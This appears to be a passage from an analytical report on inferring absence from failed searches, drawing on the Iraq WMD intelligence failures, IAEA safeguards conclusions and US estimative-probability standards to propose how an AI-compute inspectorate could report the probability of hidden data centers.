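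The Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information* puts the number of these sites at about three dozen. Suppose a government was 90% confident that its sources were good, and expected one in ten tips from good sources to lead to weapons. Good sources would produce 36 empty tips in a row about 2% of the time. If tips from bad sources never lead to weapons, 36 empty tips should have lowered the government's confidence from 90% to 17%.

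This calculation assumes that the tips were independent, which they probably weren't. If many of them came from the same few informants, 36 failures count for less. But then the original reports also deserved less weight, because they repeated one another. Analysts did overestimate how many separate sources they had. Almost all the U.S. intelligence on the mobile laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

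A tip that leads inspectors to nothing should lower the estimate both because the search failed and because it is a reason to doubt the reports that made the prior so high. An analyst who adjusts for the failed search but keeps the old prior will overestimate the probability.

Britain gave inspectors leads on 19 sites. They visited seven, partly examined another and used ground-penetrating radar at one more, according to the Iraq Inquiry. That left about half the leads unchecked, so a British official could still hope that the weapons were at one of the other sites. How reasonable that hope was depends on how many of the leads were expected to be right.

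| Sites with weapons, out of 19 | Chance that checking nine would find some | A 90% prior after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 83% |
| 3 | 88% | 53% |
| 5 | 98% | 16% |

The table overstates what inspectors could have learned, because it treats the nine sites as a random choice and assumes that inspectors always recognize weapons. But anyone who thought Iraq's programs were large, and that British intelligence knew where they were, should have been surprised when inspectors found nothing at all nine. A small stock in an unknown place would have explained the result more easily, but the governments were making a much stronger claim.

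The agencies did not reassess their conclusions after the inspectors found nothing. Lord Butler, who led a British review of the intelligence in 2004, called the lack of interest in the inspectors' results "odd". Jervis suspects that by then analysts thought their governments had already decided on war and would not welcome new doubts. Another reason may be that the agencies learned few details of the inspections. UNSCOM had lost its credibility after the press revealed its close ties to American and British intelligence, so Blix insisted that the agencies could share information with the inspectors, but the inspectors would not share information with the agencies.

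### The case for the skeptics

Still, the people who doubted the inspectors had a reasonable case. Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, had hidden a nuclear program before 1991 and had lied about its biological program for four years afterward. It had money, trained scientists and a network for buying banned goods. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had weapons programs.

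By his own account, Blix himself told Blair before the war that he tended to think Iraq was still hiding weapons, although he needed evidence and there might not be many (Iraq Inquiry). The inspectors had had less than four months to search. They had asked to interview 54 Iraqi scientists in private but managed only 14 interviews. Even those were hard to trust, because the dictatorship might punish the scientists for talking.

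The skeptics' most persistent argument was that Iraq's accounts were incomplete. Inspectors used what Blix called a material balance. They took the stock Iraq said it once had, subtracted what it had used against Iran and what it had destroyed, and asked where the rest was. Blix considered the Iraqis very good bookkeepers, so he became suspicious when the figures didn't add up. He later acknowledged that their records were probably not so good, especially for the end of the Gulf War, when they had buried munitions in a hurry.

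How much a gap in the accounts should count depends on how often an innocent country would have one. Suppose a country hiding weapons would have a gap 95% of the time. If an innocent country would have one only 10% of the time, finding a gap raises the probability of hidden weapons from 50% to 90%. But if an innocent country had destroyed its weapons hurriedly and in secret, it might have a gap 70% of the time, and finding one would raise the probability only to 58%. The skeptics probably gave too little thought to how often an innocent country would have a gap. An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake with missing chips if it didn't know how often honest companies lose track of theirs.

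Iraq also had to explain the gaps. Blix (2003) said in his last briefing to the Council, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, that the world could not be confident that Iraq's programs had ended unless it provided records or other convincing evidence. But he also said it was unjustified to conclude that something exists just because it is unaccounted for. Both statements can be true, since a country with nothing to hide can still fail to prove it.

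Iraq would have had difficulty proving that it had no banned weapons even if it had none. It said it had poured its anthrax into the ground years before, and UNMOVIC's experts doubted that anyone could still measure how much. In February 2003 Iraq gave inspectors the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons. Interviews with them might have settled some questions, but the inspectors left before they could interview more than a few of those involved in the destruction.

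Some of the real explanations were also very hard to guess, and an analyst who had proposed them in 2002 would probably have convinced nobody. According to Jervis, Iraqi scientists didn't account for some of the missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid to tell him. Saddam seems to have wanted Iran to believe that he still had weapons, even though this made it harder to get UN sanctions lifted.

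### Would better reasoning have changed the answer?

The official reviews agree that the analysis was poor but emphasize different faults. The US Senate's intelligence committee blamed groupthink and "layering", in which analysts built one judgment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. If a conclusion depends on four independent judgments, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all four are right is about 41%, but an analyst who treats the first three as facts would report 80%.

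The WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, thought the analysts' suspicion of Iraq was reasonable at first but had hardened into a presumption, until analysts were demanding evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. It also criticized them for failing to tell policymakers how little direct evidence they had.

The CIA reached a related conclusion about its own work in a 2006 review, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained six years later. According to Siasat's *CIA document reveals US analytic errors before Iraq war*, analysts spent too little time on the idea that Iraq had changed and was mostly telling the truth by the end of 1995. When Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, defected that year, he told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material, but the public heard that the programs were continuing.

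The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure, which many people blame for the errors, had changed the assessments, and Jervis largely agrees. He points out that the agencies resisted strong pressure to link Saddam to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that several of their errors about weapons began before the push for war. But he thinks the political climate encouraged too much certainty and discouraged second thoughts.

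Jervis disagrees with most critics and argues that good analysis would have made the agencies less certain without reversing their conclusion. He thinks the most reasonable judgment on the evidence available was that Iraq probably had active weapons programs and a small stock of chemical and perhaps biological weapons. Analysts believed this mainly because it fitted everything they knew about Saddam, and the individual reports mattered less than analysts realized.

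Suppose Iraq's history alone justified an 80% probability of weapons, and reports from sources such as Curveball raised it to 90%. An analyst who threw out those reports would go back to 80%. If the inspectors had a 50% chance of finding weapons if they existed, their failure would then lower the probability to 67%, and the analyst could still conclude that Iraq probably had weapons. If they had an 80% chance, the probability would drop to 44%, which is too low to support that conclusion.

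Jervis is therefore probably right about chemical and biological weapons, which inspectors could easily have missed. His argument is less convincing for the nuclear program. Nuclear work is harder to hide, and by March 2003 ElBaradei had given the Security Council a good explanation for the tubes, the main evidence that Iraq had restarted the program. The State Department's intelligence bureau had already said in 2002 that the evidence was too weak to show a revived program. A careful analyst could have agreed with the bureau before the invasion and still suspected that Iraq had chemical weapons.

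## Reporting what remains uncertain

The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons contained unexplained statements of confidence, according to NIU, the US intelligence agencies' university. If analysts write that they have "high confidence" in a judgment, readers can't tell whether the judgment is very probably true or only rests on good sources. A report on a failed search for a hidden data center could leave officials unsure in the same way. It needs to give officials a finding they can act on and critics enough detail to redo the calculation with their own numbers.

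The International Atomic Energy Agency, which conducts nuclear inspections, reports a yearly conclusion about each state without giving a probability. US intelligence agencies instead express uncertainty with a fixed set of words that each stand for a range of percentages.

### The IAEA's broader conclusion

The best result a state can get from the IAEA is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Only states that apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, can receive it. IAEA (2014) describes the steps behind it. A group of specialists evaluates everything the agency knows about the state, including inspection results, satellite images, trade data and tips from other governments. The agency must have done enough checks and followed up every discrepancy. If it has found no sign that the state diverted declared material,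 and no sign of undeclared material or activities, it concludes "on that basis" that all the material is in peaceful use. It must reconfirm the conclusion every year.

The broader conclusion that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" is therefore a claim about the country, inferred from a search that found no sign of secret activities. How well the search supports that claim depends on how likely it was to find secret activities if there had been any.

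The agency has sometimes been more open about this. In *IAEA Safeguards*, Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues trace how the agency's wording changed. Early statements covered only the material that states had placed under safeguards. After Iraq's secret program came to light, the agency warned in its statement for 1991 that violations "could occur without detection by the Agency, particularly at non-declared facilities". In its report for 1999, it used the term "broader conclusion" for the first time and wrote that it had found no indication of undeclared material or activities in two states. In a 2002 paper, the agency acknowledged that all safeguards conclusions are subject to uncertainty. Hibbs and colleagues suggest repeating this in the yearly reports.

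The number of states with the broader conclusion had grown from two to 70 by 2018. It was 75 in 2024, according to the IAEA. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the latest count, for 2025, as 75 again, with evaluations still under way for another 63 states that have the necessary agreements. The agency's work in 2025 included nearly 3,000 field verifications and more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

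The agency withholds the conclusion when it can't do the checks. It did so for Ukraine, because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some declared material, although they found nothing that raised a concern about weapons. At several Iranian facilities, it could draw no conclusion even about material that Iran had previously declared.

Because the IAEA is willing to withhold the conclusion, receiving it is informative. But the wording is the same for every state that receives it. Figures in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) imply that 42 of the 70 states that received it in 2018 had nuclear facilities and 28 had none. The wording doesn't show how likely inspectors would have been to find a secret plant in any of these states.

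### Why the conclusion has no probability

At declared sites, the IAEA aims for a 90%, 50% or 20% chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection. For undeclared activities, it sets the level of effort only in "more general terms". Listner and colleagues tried to estimate the probability of detecting such activities, but in 2020 Carlson and other safeguards experts still listed such estimates as an unsolved problem.

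The agency also lacks a prior. Its analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain weapons material, but its rules exclude any judgment about whether the state intends to use those routes. This helps protect the agency from accusations of bias. But without some estimate of intentions, it can't set a prior and therefore can't calculate a posterior.

Publishing a probability would also be awkward for an organization that depends on its members' cooperation. Reporting a 3% chance that a country has a secret weapons program would sound like an accusation, even if that were the lowest figure for any country with a nuclear industry.

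An AI inspectorate could avoid accusing anyone by publishing only its detection probability for each size of site and letting each government supply its own prior. If it reported a 50% chance of finding a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, a failed search would lower a government's estimate from 2% to 1%, or from 20% to 11%. The inspectorate would still have to defend the 50%, and the inspected state would probably argue that the true figure was higher and its rivals that it was lower.

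### Words that stand for percentages

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts judged that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped run the office responsible, later used this example to argue for more precise language in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). Collins (2018), in *How likely is “likely”?*, recounts that Kent had taken the phrase to mean about 65%, but when he asked members of the board that had agreed on the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

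Kent wanted to tie each expression of likelihood to a number, with "almost certain" at about 93% and "probable" at about 75%, but he did not persuade his colleagues. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a CIA survey in which readers broadly agreed on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents but disagreed widely about other terms. In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines.

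After the September 11 attacks and the Iraq estimate, Congress required the agencies to express uncertainty properly. The rules they now follow are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the version from the office that oversees the US agencies, requires analysts to choose from these terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
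| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable something is, from confidence, which is how good the analyst's basis for that judgment is. Two analysts could both put the chance of a hidden data center at 5%, but one who had tested the search on 100 disguised sites would report much more confidence than one who had guessed how well it works. The directive bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them.

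The verbal probability bands are too coarse for most findings about hidden data centers, which will be low probabilities. A search with a 75% detection probability could lower a 19% prior to 5.5%, and the analyst would have to write "very unlikely" both before and after. "Almost no chance" covers everything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, and no term covers anything below 1%. A verifier could keep the words for readers who want them, but should put the number beside each one.

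### Do numbers mislead?

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser have written much of the recent argument for stating probabilities as numbers. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015) examines the debate in spring 2011 over whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Officials' estimates ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into one figure. A statement of confidence is then most useful if it indicates how much new information might change that figure.

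Suppose the prior probability of a hidden site is 5%, and analysts think the search's detection probability is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. A failed search lowers the probability of a site to 4.0% if the detection probability is 20%, and to 1.0% if it is 80%. Using the average detection probability of 50% gives 2.6%. An official who has to decide today needs only the 2.6% figure, but one who can wait should also know that better tests of the search could move it to 1% or 4%.

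Critics of numerical probabilities worry about false precision, because a figure such as 2.6% looks like a measurement even when its inputs are partly guesses. In 2018, Friedman, Zeckhauser and three colleagues studied nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They found that rounding the forecasts to seven verbal categories made them less accurate, so the extra detail was informative.

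The tournament only partly supports giving precise probabilities for hidden data centers, because its forecasters eventually learned the answers to their questions and could improve, while a verifier may never learn whether a site existed. A report could sensibly give "about 3%" and put the decimals in an appendix for readers who want to check the calculation.

Another worry is that officials might give a number too much weight and take bigger risks because of it. Friedman, Zeckhauser and the psychologist Jennifer Lerner tested this in 2017 by giving national security professionals hypothetical decisions, with the probabilities in words for some and in numbers for others. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering more information. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence,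 especially among those who were bad at estimating.

So numerical estimates seem safer for the officials who read the report than for the analysts who write it. A verifier could reduce the risk for analysts by scoring them on questions with known answers, such as how many disguised test sites a search will find. The experiments don't show what happens when a politician quotes only the convenient end of a range. But vague words are at least as easy to misuse, and misuse is easier to spot when the report includes a number.

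### One assessment from start to finish

The next example uses invented inputs. Analysts assign an 84% chance to a country having no hidden site, and consider three possible sizes for the largest one if any exist. A year of satellite images, power records and inspections reveals no hidden site, and inspectors have resolved every alarm.

| Largest hidden site (H100-equivalents) | Prior | Chance that the search finds it | Prior × chance of a miss | Probability after a null result |
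|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| None | 84% | – | 84.0% | 87.9% |

The fourth column adds up to 95.6%, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column.

The search nearly rules out the largest site, lowering its probability from 1% to about 0.1%. It halves the probability of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. It barely lowers the probability of a site with 1,000, from 10% to 9.4%.

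A report that gave only the total would hide this, because the probability of a hidden site of any size falls from 16% to 12%, which makes the year's search look almost useless. Reporting "no evidence of hidden data centers" would be just as misleading in the other direction, because readers would probably take it to cover the small site too.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the owner has a disguise that defeats every method the verifier uses, and that the detection probabilities above apply only if there is no such disguise. This shared failure lowers them to 8%, 40% and 72% and, unlike an ordinary miss, persists from year to year. The table compares one year of finding nothing with five, leaving out any new projects that start in the meantime.

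| Largest hidden site | One year, no shared failure | One year, shared failure | Five years, no shared failure | Five years, shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4% | 9.5% | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| 10,000 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.17% | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.10% | 0.29% | 0.00001% | 0.22% |

The shared failure matters most for the largest site, which the search seemed most likely to find. It almost triples that site's remaining probability after one year, and raises it from 1 in 9 million to about 1 in 460 after five years. It makes little difference for the smallest site, which the search would probably have missed anyway.

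An analyst could reasonably object that a disguise good enough for 1,000 chips might not work for 100,000, which draw about 100 megawatts. If the chance of a perfect disguise were only 5% for the largest site, its probability after one year would be 0.15% instead of 0.29%. Nobody has good evidence for either figure. The report should therefore give the result with and without the shared failure, so readers can see how much depends on it. Under Directive 203, analysts should similarly state their key assumptions and explain what follows if those assumptions are wrong.

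### A form for the finding

Officials could compare findings across years and countries more easily if every report used the same form. The version below combines the two larger sizes from the example. The best estimates include the shared failure, and the ranges are again invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Size threshold | Any single site with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more |
| Period covered | Sites operating between January and December of the search year |
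| Prior range | 3% to 12%, best estimate 6%, from unexplained chip purchases and the record of past treaty violations |
| Detection estimates and their basis | 30% to 70%, best estimate 45%, from trials on disguised sites and a 20% allowance for a disguise that defeats every method |
| Posterior range | 0.9% to 8.7%, best estimate 3.4% |
| What would change the judgment | A credible report from a builder or engineer, a newly discovered gap of 20,000 chips, a refused inspection, or new trials in which searchers find far fewer disguised sites |

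The report should state the size threshold and the period covered, so that readers don't apply the finding to a smaller site or a later year. It should give the basis for each estimate, because a detection probability measured in 100 trials deserves more trust than the same number agreed on in a meeting. The report should also list any unresolved alarms, since the calculation assumes there are none.

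The low end of the posterior range combines the lowest prior with the highest detection probability, and the high end combines the highest prior with the lowest detection probability. Both combinations are probably less likely than something in between, so the report also needs to give a best estimate. Readers can also see from the ranges that the disagreement about the prior matters more here. Varying the prior with the detection probability fixed at 45% gives posteriors from 1.7% to 7.0%, while varying the detection probability with the prior fixed at 6% gives only 1.9% to 4.3%. Tracing more of the missing chips would therefore probably reduce the disagreement more than running more trials.

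For a minister, the form could shrink to a few sentences:

*There is about a 3% chance that the state had a hidden data center with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents last year. Analysts have only moderate confidence in this figure, because they have tested the search on few disguised sites. The search was too weak to say much about smaller sites.*

The minister's version should keep the last sentence, which is the one an official in a hurry would be most tempted to cut.

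The following year's report should explain any change in the estimate. A fall from 3% to 2% might come from another search that found nothing, or from analysts deciding that the state was less likely to cheat than they had thought. Only the first of these is evidence from inspections. Directive 203 likewise requires analysts to explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones.

Some of the form, such as a list of the disguises that the search failed to detect, may have to stay secret. A verifier could publish the numbers and show the trial results to a small group of experts from several countries. Hibbs and colleagues, who don't consider the IAEA's internal procedures particularly sensitive, recommend that the agency tell its members more about how it measures its own performance.

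### How much remaining risk is acceptable

Whether 3% is low enough depends on what the site could do. Parshall's figures for small clusters imply that a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 4,200 H100-equivalents running for one year. A hidden site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about four years, one with 10,000 would need about five months, and one with 100,000 would need about two weeks.

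Suppose a government can demand a special round of inspections aimed at one size of site, and the round would certainly find the site in time. By the same test as for a single visit, the highest probability the government should accept without acting is:

acceptable probability = cost of acting / harm

The $40 million cost of each round, which includes the diplomatic damage, is an assumption. The harm figures are invented too. They rise faster than the size of the site because a large site leaves other governments so little time to react.

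| Largest hidden site | Harm if nobody stops it | Acceptable probability | After one clean year | With the shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50 million | 80% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | $1 billion | 4% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 100,000 | $20 billion | 0.2% | 0.10% | 0.29% |

The government can accept the remaining probability at every site size unless the search methods could all fail for the same reason. In that case, only the largest site justifies more inspections, even though it is by far the least likely to exist. Those inspections would need a new method, because the same disguise would defeat the old ones. A new method with only a 50% chance of finding the site would double the acceptable probability to 0.4%, and the extra round of inspections would no longer be worth its cost.

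Some responses, such as leaving the agreement, address hidden sites of every size at once, so a government considering them should add up the expected harm across all sizes. In the example, the sum is about $52 million without the shared failure and $94 million with it. The total probability of a hidden site rises only from 12.1% to 12.9%, so an official who looked only at that figure would conclude that the shared failure hardly mattered.

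Governments will disagree about the harm at least as much as about the probabilities. Some people think a large secret project could threaten human survival, and would put the harm far above $20 billion. If the harm were $2 trillion, the acceptable probability for the largest site would be 0.002%, and no search with a realistic allowance for shared failures could lower a 1% prior that far. Someone with that view should put more effort into keeping chips from disappearing.

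An inspectorate may also have to report sites that do little harm. Carlson and colleagues point out that even a small amount of undeclared nuclear material can put a state in breach, although inspectors at declared sites plan around much larger quantities. Similarly, an undeclared data center just above an AI agreement's size threshold is a violation even if it could not train a dangerous system. The inspectorate should report the probability of a violation separately from the probability of serious harm and let governments weigh the two.

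The harm from a site of a given size will also grow as algorithms improve. If developers learned to train the same system with a tenth of the computing power, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could do what one with 10,000 does now. The acceptable probability that such a site exists would drop from 80% to 4%, so the 9.4% remaining after a year of searching without finding one would be too high.
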